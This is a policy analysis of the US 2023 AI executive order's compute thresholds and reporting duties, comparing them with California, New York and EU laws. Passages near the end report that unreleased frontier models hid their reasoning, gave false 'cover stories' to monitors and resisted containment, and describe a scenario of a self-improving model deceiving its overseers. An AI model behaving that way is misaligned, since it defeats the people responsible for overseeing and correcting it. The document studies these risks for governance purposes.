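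The government could also use the DPA to require information from developers that had no testing agreement with AISI, which in August 2024 included Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreements, could have withdrawn their cooperation, but a company that received a BIS survey was legally required to respond.

But BIS had apparently used this advantage only once, so the training plans companies had reported to it were probably out of date by January 2025.

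## Which models and clusters crossed the thresholds

Two American companies seem to have trained models with more than 10^26 operations while the 2023 order was in force. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 over the following months. Neither company had released its model when Trump revoked the order. Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it.

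### How outsiders estimate training compute

The simplest way to estimate training compute is to count the arithmetic operations. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more per parameter to work out how the parameters should change. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, according to *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, the nonprofit whose research BIS cited. If the model goes through the data more than once, the result is multiplied by the number of passes.

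Meta published both numbers for its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is a little over a third of Biden's threshold for general models. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that part, so a very large model may take less computation than its size suggests.

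Many developers keep their parameter counts and data sizes secret. In those cases, Epoch estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, which lowers utilization. Epoch's guide gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, but in a separate analysis Epoch assumed only 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training.

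If the hardware is also secret, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI also grades the entries in its database. It considers those marked "Confident" accurate within a factor of three, "Likely" within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within a factor of 30.

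A speculative estimate of 10^26 is therefore weak evidence of whether a model was above the threshold. The developer can calculate the total much more accurately from its records of chips and running times, which is one reason a government might ask the developer for it.

### What the cluster threshold meant in chips

The Nvidia H100 was the standard chip for training large models in 2024. Its peak speed is about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, the number format that most developers then used for training. Biden's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second therefore corresponded to about 100,000 chips:

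10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 40 percent utilization, such a cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. It would take 39 days at 30 percent utilization and 23 days at 50 percent.

xAI brought a cluster of almost exactly this size online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024. The cluster, called Colossus, had 100,000 H100s in Tennessee, more than any other single AI cluster according to Fortune (2024). By the calculation above, it was about 1 percent short of the threshold. But an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the order did not specify a precision. Counted in 8-bit operations, the threshold falls to about 50,000 chips and Colossus was far above it. The measure in BIS's November 2026 chip export rule avoids this ambiguity because it takes precision into account.

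The question soon stopped mattering for xAI, which doubled Colossus to roughly 200,000 chips, as R&D World reported around the launch of Grok 3.

Clusters have since become much larger. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs each month. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the site could reach 10^26 in about six days. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chip company Broadcom shipped enough TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone to equal the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is enough for about 20 clusters at Biden's threshold.

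### BIS's estimate in September 2024

BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies covered both models and clusters. BIS also said the minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", which was right for general models that companies had released. The largest model of 2024 in Epoch's database was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

However, the Epoch AI research that BIS cited was five months old, and it included a calculation that the top models would pass 10^26 during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. The words "in use" also left out models that companies were still training, which were the most likely to be above the threshold.

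The actual number of companies was probably near the bottom of BIS's range. OpenAI may have exceeded the model threshold by then, and xAI was at the cluster threshold. Microsoft, which owned the data centers that OpenAI used, may also have had a large enough cluster. In the Federal Register, BIS predicted that the number would grow as the technology advanced, although the Secretary could slow that growth by raising the thresholds.

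### Runs that finished before the revocation

The reporting duty in Biden's order covered ongoing and planned training, so a company could have to report a training run long before anyone outside the company had heard of the model.

Epoch has published two very different estimates for GPT-4.5. Working from test scores, it arrived at 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. For a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, and estimated that OpenAI had trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, the low and high ends give:

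- 40,000 chips for 90 days: about 1.2 × 10^26 operations
- 100,000 chips for 165 days: about 5.6 × 10^26 operations

The hardware estimate is more convincing. Inferring compute from test scores gives too low a figure for a model that performs poorly for its size, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing in that way. Still, the smallest cluster and shortest run would reach 10^26 operations only if utilization was at least about 33 percent, so the model could have fallen short of the threshold.

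The case for Grok 3 is stronger. In early January 2025, Musk announced that xAI had finished pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He said this had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2 (Shilov, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). Epoch's estimate for Grok 2 is 3.0 × 10^25, which would put Grok 3 at about 3 × 10^26. Running 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization from the start of September to early January would give about 4.2 × 10^26. Epoch's own estimate for the finished model is 4.6 × 10^26, and even a third of that would be above the threshold.

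xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it the first model in its dataset above 10^26. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 later the same month. The threshold had therefore caught no released general model by the time of the revocation, but it had probably caught two unreleased ones.

It is unknown whether BIS learned about either run through the reporting duty. OpenAI may have described its plans for GPT-4.5 in its answer to the January 2024 survey, which went out about four months before the run seems to have started. xAI was less than a year old then, so BIS could have exempted it. Even if xAI answered, it probably did not have to report runs it planned later.

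The proposed quarterly rule would have worked much better here. If it had been in force throughout 2024, OpenAI would have had to report a training run starting in May by 15 April, about ten months before it released GPT-4.5. If xAI was already planning to start training Grok 3 that autumn, it would have had to report the run by 15 July, about seven months before release.

GPT-4.5 also exposed a weakness in the cluster threshold. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power for the run, so the company trained across several. Biden's interim threshold applied only to machines in one data center, so OpenAI could have trained a reportable model on clusters that were each too small for their owner to report. BIS proposed dropping the single-site condition, but it also proposed raising the minimum network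 speed for a cluster to count, which might still have excluded such an arrangement.

### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI. Epoch puts the total for Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In a study of the resources xAI used, it estimated 246 million H100-hours, or about 3.5 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization. The row for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 relies on a forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, which suggests 10 to 25 times the compute of the original GPT-4.

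| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Method and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips and training time, with xAI's statements; Epoch rates it "high-precision" |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 | Test scores for the lower figure; chips and time for the range |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier Claude models; speculative, probably 0.5 to 2 × 10^26 |
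| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 3.5 to 5 × 10^26 | Chip-hours and vague statements from xAI |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Comparison of training methods; no reliable figure |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 2 to 5 × 10^26 | Informal estimate from the chips available in 2024 |

The table stops at 2025 because public estimates have fallen behind. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run, though developers had almost certainly done larger ones. The biggest data center on Epoch's list, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in about four days.

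### Biological models

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, at 10^23 operations, and at least one developer had crossed it before the revocation. EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a model that can design proteins, in June 2024. It reported using about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train the largest version, roughly ten times the threshold.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center, announced Evo 2 in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the formula above. Training took several months, so most of it must have happened while the 2023 order was in force.

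BIS's statement about "all or virtually all models in use" was wrong for biological models, because the order's threshold for them was 10^23 operations. That much computation is within reach of a university, since a hundred H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about 29 days. Epoch searched for biological models above 10^25 operations and found none, so the order's general threshold would have covered no biological models.

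It is less clear that either developer had to report. Five months before EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, BIS sent its survey to companies it had identified. Biden's order applied to companies, a term that might not have covered a nonprofit like the Arc Institute. BIS defined companies more broadly, but its quarterly rule left out biological models, and the promised survey of them apparently never appeared. Released models had already crossed only the lower threshold, which BIS had done the least to enforce.

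Compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. Including them would have barely changed the number of operations used in training.

### How well compute tracked danger

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's argument that a compute threshold works well as a first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is easier to measure than other things that go into a model. Officials can then look more closely at the models above the threshold. A first filter can catch some harmless models, but it shouldn't miss many dangerous ones. By that standard, the 10^26 threshold was too high for 2024 and 2025.

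OpenAI's o1 beat the earlier models in AISI's cybersecurity tests but probably fell below the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI probably built it on GPT-4o, and Epoch assumes the extra training added 1 to 30 percent to the original model's compute. Even with Epoch's high estimate for GPT-4o, the total is about 6.5 × 10^25 operations.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, was also below the threshold. After the AI researcher Ethan Mollick wrote about the model, Anthropic contacted him to say that it "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

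These models were so capable for their size mainly because developers had changed their training methods. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later phase that refines a model's behavior. Then they found ways to train models to reason through problems step by step. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch considers this a rough estimate, and the figure varies by test.

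GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding, with less training compute. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on a combined index of test results, 150.0 against 147.4, in figures from Epoch AI. Grok 4's large training run had not made it clearly better than its competitors. "They kind of tried to brute force their way to a result," Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said of xAI in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

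Reasoning training also made compute harder to count. BIS's definition of training included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. But its proposed threshold applied to a "training run", and BIS did not say whether a developer that refined an existing model had to add the compute used to train the original. If not, a developer could have split a large project into a pretraining run and a reinforcement learning run that were each below 10^26. Epoch thinks it is also debatable whether a small model that learns from a larger model's text should have the larger model's training compute added to its total.

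Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Epoch assumes a utilization of 5 to 20 percent, so a month of reinforcement learning adds fewer operations to the total than a month of pretraining on the same chips. This matters more as developers expand reinforcement learning. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing power on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

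The threshold would have worked better for finding companies than models. Once a company had notified BIS of one large run under the quarterly rule, BIS could have asked open-ended questions about the safety of its dual-use foundation models. OpenAI's notice about GPT-4.5 could therefore have led to questions about o1. A company that never planned a run above 10^26 and owned no large cluster would have avoided such questions, but few leading American developers were in that position by the end of 2024.

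Commerce could also have lowered the threshold, since Biden had told the Secretary to keep it up to date. Kumar and Manning discuss tying it to the largest training run so far. If developers had to report any model trained with at least a tenth of the record compute, the threshold after Grok 3 would have been 4.6 × 10^25. That would have covered Claude Opus 4 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch estimates at 3.4 × 10^25. A relative threshold also rises with every new record, so a model that can help someone make a pathogen could fall below it without becoming any safer.

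### Forecasts and what happened

Two groups forecast how many models would exceed 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning started with the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold each year. They assumed developers would use 40 percent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divided this share among large and small models as it had been divided from 2017 to 2023. Epoch instead projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time, then estimated how many other models would come close to it.

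| Total models above 10^26 | Kumar and Manning: median and 90 percent range | Epoch AI: median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | Not given here |
| End of 2029 | Not forecast | Over 200 |

Epoch's median is very uncertain. Its cautious scenario gives about 10 models for the start of 2027, and its aggressive scenario gives about 80. Both groups counted only notable models, such as those that set records or have many users, so the true totals could be higher.

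For 2025, the forecasts look reasonable or slightly high. Of the models in the table of releases above, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were almost certainly over the threshold, and GPT-4.5 probably was. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 may have been. This gives two to six models, plus any that outsiders could not estimate. Kumar and Manning's range fits this count better than Epoch's median.

The largest training runs also grew more slowly in 2025, partly because reasoning training was a cheaper way to improve models and partly because developers lacked chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year and would have needed about half of them for three months to pretrain a model with 10^27 operations. He did not expect anyone to do this until 2027. His forecast may have been too cautious, since the Indiana data center could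 complete such a run in about six weeks.

No one seems to have published a count for 2026, so the forecasts of 24 and 30 models cannot be checked. Kumar and Manning worried that numbers like these would strain governments that had to oversee every model above a fixed threshold. The strain on BIS would have been smaller, because a single company can train many of the models and would have reported them all in the same quarterly notice.

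## How reporting without enforcement powers could reduce risk

BIS could punish a company for ignoring its survey, but not for releasing a dangerous model. Knowingly lying in a response would also have been a separate crime. Suppose a developer had truthfully told BIS in 2024 that its newest model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The developer would have met its reporting duty, and section 4.2 gave officials no way to stop it from releasing the model the next day.

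A report could therefore reduce risk only by changing what somebody did next. Officials might get an early warning, or learn enough to act under another law. Companies might test and protect their models more carefully because they had to describe how they did it. Officials who read these reports for years might also get better at judging AI risks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives similar reasons for reporting but also lists many ways it can fail.

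### Early warning

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) illustrates early warning with a hypothetical case. A company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells a coordinating office in the government, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA verifies the result and informs the National Security Council. The company tightens its security and works with federal agencies, using the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

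Reporting that can't block a release could still reduce risk by giving defenders time to prepare. This works only if the company runs a test that reveals the danger and reports the result promptly. Someone in government must then understand the report and pass it to people who can build a defense before an attacker has the capability the test revealed. This is most plausible for cyberattacks, because software flaws can sometimes be fixed quickly. Preparing for a new pathogen takes much longer. If a model is escaping its developer's control, the developer may be the only one able to respond quickly.

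The 2023 scheme was weak at getting reports to the right people. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, BIS was not in a position to share reports across agencies on the scale required, and no agency clearly had responsibility for dangers such as deception by a model. BIS often surveys industries at the request of the Defense Department, Homeland Security or NASA, according to the Federal Register, but those surveys usually cover matters such as employment and supply chains, which rarely call for a response within days.

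Under the proposed quarterly rule, BIS would have learned of training runs early but might have learned of dangers late, because the rule did not require companies to report urgent findings immediately. For example, a company might have sent its notice on 15 April, answered BIS's questions by mid-May, and discovered a dangerous ability on 20 May. Its next notice would have been due on 15 July. BIS would then have sent new questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer, so BIS might not have learned of the danger until mid-August, nearly three months after the company did.

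Officials also need time to respond. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* questioned whether the 30-day window in a 2026 order was long enough, because even the fastest rulemaking might take about 60 days. The quarterly rule's six-month planning horizon would have given them more time. But a company can't report the abilities of a model it hasn't trained yet, so officials could have used that time only for general preparation.

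### Action under other laws

A report might also show officials when to use a power they already have. Bullock and colleagues list 15 sets of legal authorities that could apply to frontier models, including export licensing, conditions on federal contracts, and the ban on disclosing nuclear weapons data. For example, if a company's confidential test results contradicted its public claims about safety, the Federal Trade Commission might investigate it for deceiving customers.

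This works only if a suitable law exists, the report reaches the agency that administers it, and the evidence justifies acting. The government can sometimes act forcefully without a new AI law. In June 2026, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). But Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing powers do not provide a system for licensing the training and release of models, which would almost certainly need new legislation. Many of the powers they list concern foreign transactions, consumer protection or weapons materials, and would be hard to use against a model that is dangerous while it is still inside an American company's data center.

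This use of reports also conflicts with early warning, because the more trouble a report can cause a company, the more reason the company has not to look for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. The 2023 order was vulnerable to this because it required companies to report tests but not to run them. In some cases, testing itself could be legally risky. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that a tester who got a model to reveal nuclear secrets might face criminal penalties for receiving them.

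Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbors, which would protect companies from liability arising from what they report. This would probably make companies more candid, but it would also prevent some of the legal action that a report might otherwise trigger.

### Better testing and security

A company that has to describe its safety tests may run more of them, because its executives would presumably rather not tell the government that they had never checked whether their model could help someone make biological weapons. An engineer who has to write down how the company protects its model weights may also notice a missing safeguard. Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to put the most pressure on less cautious developers, who would have to invest more in safety to withstand the scrutiny.

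This assumes that companies care what officials think of their answers. Companies had some commercial reason to care, since BIS planned to use the reports to judge which models were secure enough for defense products. But a company that wants defense business also has a reason to make its answers look good.

The evidence for this effect is indirect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. It also describes how David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers have found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened.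 These cases show the value of giving skilled outsiders access, but they are weaker evidence for a questionnaire, because BIS would have read the company's own account of its systems and might never have discovered what Rein did.

Confidentiality also limits the pressure on companies to improve. Charnock and colleagues think companies may improve their practices to look better than their rivals. That works only if people can compare the companies, and BIS had to keep their answers secret.

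### Official expertise

Governments have often misjudged where AI was heading. Kolt and colleagues note, for example, that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models. Officials who regularly saw companies' training plans and test results might have been less likely to make such a mistake.

Even from a reassuring report, officials can learn what a thorough test looks like, how quickly abilities are improving, or how much computation companies plan to use next. But the government needs reports that keep coming and technically skilled staff who stay long enough to learn from them. Most of this benefit therefore depended on BIS finishing the quarterly rule or repeating the survey.

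Knowledge is also of limited use in an emergency that nobody has planned for. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wanted the government to write response plans for particular AI dangers and practice them in regular drills. They noted that the National Preparedness Report, which covers the country's readiness for disasters, did not include AI risks.

### A simple calculation

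Suppose a company has trained a model that will cause serious harm unless somebody outside the company responds. The expected value of a reporting duty for that model is roughly:

chance that the company's tests reveal the danger × chance that officials would not otherwise learn of it in time × chance that they act effectively × harm averted if they do

The numbers here are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates. Say the tests have a 50 percent chance of revealing the danger, there is a 40 percent chance that officials would not otherwise have learned of it, and officials have a 10 percent chance of acting effectively. If effective action would avert 100 units of harm, the duty averts an average of two:

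0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 2

In the table, each row varies one probability and keeps the others at their central values.

| Illustrative probability | Low | Central | High | Average harm averted, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal the danger | 30% | 50% | 80% | 1.2 to 3.2 units |
| Officials would not otherwise learn in time | 20% | 40% | 70% | 1.0 to 3.5 units |
| Officials act effectively | 2% | 10% | 40% | 0.4 to 8.0 units |

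With these numbers, the chance of effective action matters most because it is the lowest and most uncertain of the probabilities, although doubling any of them would double the result. That chance could be very low, since officials had no power over release and no agency was clearly in charge, or fairly high for a danger that operators can fix with a software patch. Someone who thinks officials would usually find a way to act has more reason to worry about the quality of companies' tests.

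The amount of harm at stake affects whether the duty is worth its cost, but not which probability matters most. If companies spent 50,000 hours a year complying with the quarterly rule, ten times the BIS estimate, at $200 an hour, it would cost them $10 million a year. If effective action would avert $10 billion in damage, the central probabilities would make the duty worth $200 million per dangerous model, enough to cover its cost if one such model appeared every 20 years. With all three probabilities at their low values, the duty would be worth only $12 million per model, and a dangerous model would have to appear almost every year to cover the cost.

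The calculation can overstate the benefit of reporting because the probabilities are not independent. A careful company's tests might reveal 80 percent of dangers, and the company might voluntarily tell officials about nearly all of them, leaving only a 10 percent chance that officials would not learn of a danger without the duty to report. The duty would then give officials new information in 8 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.1). If a careless company's tests reveal 10 percent of dangers, and there is an 80 percent chance that officials would not otherwise learn of them, the result is also 8 percent. Averaging the two companies' probabilities before multiplying would give about 20 percent (0.45 × 0.45).

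Companies that test well may share their results without being legally required to, and companies that would otherwise say nothing may have few results to share. A reporting duty is therefore more useful if it also makes careless companies test.

### The skeptical case

The simplest objection is that companies would be reporting on themselves. A company might deliberately mislead officials, or leave out a result its managers had not understood. Kolt and colleagues propose independent auditors and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Wasil and colleagues would go further by placing government auditors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors at power plants. They also suggest interviewing researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, because researchers are often the first to notice a model's new ability.

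BIS proposed none of these checks, though it might have been able to add some without a new law. Besides reports, section 705 of the DPA covers sworn testimony and inspections of a company's records and premises. Using those powers on AI developers would have been more intrusive than a survey and would probably have prompted the lawsuit that BIS had so far avoided.

Skeptics also doubt that the test results would have been very informative. Experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* worried that existing tests missed important dangers, and that a test built for one company's model could be hard to use on another's. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that it is relatively clear what information governments should request, and that regulators can write specific requirements. This argument is convincing for facts such as how much computation a company used,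 who can access the weights, and which tests it ran, but less so for whether the model is dangerous, which is the question officials care about most.

Even a good test can miss a danger that depends on how people use the model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen warned that a model could seem unremarkable when tested alone but become a powerful hacking tool as part of an automated system with access to real infrastructure.

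The government may also have lacked enough people who could interpret the reports. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments still have to build this capacity, and they recommend funding agencies to do so. Few companies were above the thresholds, so the number of reports would have been manageable. It was harder to find staff who could recognize a worrying result in a long technical answer and knew whom to call about it.

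Leaks may be the most serious drawback of reporting. At the House Oversight Committee hearing in March 2024, Nancy Mace noted that hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email the year before, and asked whether the department could keep companies' secrets from China. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson said no, while Nicol Turner Lee said yes. Mace was drawing partly on Brookings' *How the White House's AI executive order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities*, in which John Villasenor argues that a government database of computing clusters would give an enemy a list of targets.

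The target list is probably the weaker part of this argument, because a huge data center is hard to hide and outsiders already study such sites with satellite images. A leak would be worse if it revealed how a company guards its weights, or test results explaining how to get dangerous help from a model. Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive findings with only some agencies, which reduces the risk but also means fewer officials can act on a warning.

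Thierer and Chilson worried instead that officials might use the information to pressure companies over speech. Turner Lee replied that critics were confusing surveillance with accountability for high-stakes uses of AI. The order's interim list of tests partly supports her, since it did not mention political opinions, but the proposed rule's open-ended questions gave companies less protection against such pressure.

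Mace also feared that the duty would scare off new developers. This seems unlikely at a threshold that only very well-funded companies could reach.

Many of the defenders' replies depend on auditors, safe harbors or specialist staff. These are good arguments for a better reporting system, but they do not show that the one Trump revoked would have worked well.

### Models used only inside a company

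AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Little is publicly known about this use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected that the most advanced systems would increasingly stay inside the companies that built them. These models can be riskier than public ones because, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies may run internal versions with fewer safeguards, sometimes ones that comply with any request, and let them change code or start training runs.

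When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors study it. A model used only inside the company gets none of this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who may have the power to demand information about a dangerous model but can't use it until they know which company to ask.

The 2023 order was fairly well suited to this problem because its reporting duty depended on training, not release. The quarterly rule would have required a company to notify BIS of a large planned training run even if it never intended to release the model, so BIS would have known whom to ask. Confidential reports also have an advantage over public ones here. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details of internal use privately to regulators or trusted outsiders, because publishing them could reveal a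 company's plans to competitors, push rivals to speed up their own research, and help attackers or misaligned models evade safeguards.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story based on more than two dozen sources, reported in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed their companies could release them safely. Unreleased models had already caused harm, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements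 that could slow releases.

A reporting duty could give officials this kind of information directly, along with test results, so they would not have to rely on anonymous employees speaking to a journalist. Companies sometimes disclose such information voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues note that before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed test results and disclosed a large jump in the model's hacking ability. But without a reporting duty, a company can choose when to disclose and what to leave out.

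The order's trigger suited internal models better than its questions did. Those questions did not directly cover what a company used its models for. Charnock and colleagues would ask how long a model works without human direction, how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has checked if the model can fool its monitors. BIS could have asked these questions under the quarterly rule's open-ended heading, but the answers might soon have been out of date, because a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools every day.

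The tests may also become less reliable as models improve, and a company can't report a danger that its model has concealed from it. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. One researcher expected models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

These effects can offset each other in the illustrative calculation. For a public model that government staff have already tested, the chance that officials would miss a danger without the reporting duty might be only 20 percent. With the other inputs at their central values, the duty then averts one unit of harm. If that chance is 80 percent for an internal model, the duty averts four units. But if the internal model can hide its abilities, so that tests reveal the danger only 20 percent of the time instead of 50, the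 duty averts 1.6 units.

Officials may also find it harder to act. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company uses a model to automate its own AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Tests suggest the model will soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but executives refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. The model then surpasses the best human scientists within a few days to a few months, possibly before the company's next quarterly report is due. Wasil and colleagues think the government should respond within 48 hours by halting the model's development and securing its weights. A report under the 2023 order might have alerted officials to the danger, but the order gave them no authority to halt development or secure the weights.

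## Evidence from state and European reporting laws

Three other governments have passed laws that make frontier developers report on safety. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026. The answers to the 2024 survey are still secret, so the best available evidence of what mandatory reporting achieves comes from these laws.

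### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a project into two runs, which BIS's proposal might have allowed. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

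Those large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that this report can be part of the system card, which many developers already published with new models. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security if published.

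Other information goes confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Biden's order did not require such summaries. The summaries cover only assessments that companies have made, so California, like BIS under that order, relies on companies to look for problems.

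All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the kinds of incident covered, which include a loss of control that injures people and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

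SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, which Biden's order did not. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an engineer who came across a problem while doing other work.

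### New York and the European Union

New York's law began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it, writing that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum and reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers, broad authority to write further rules.

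The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded this threshold but fell below Biden's. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

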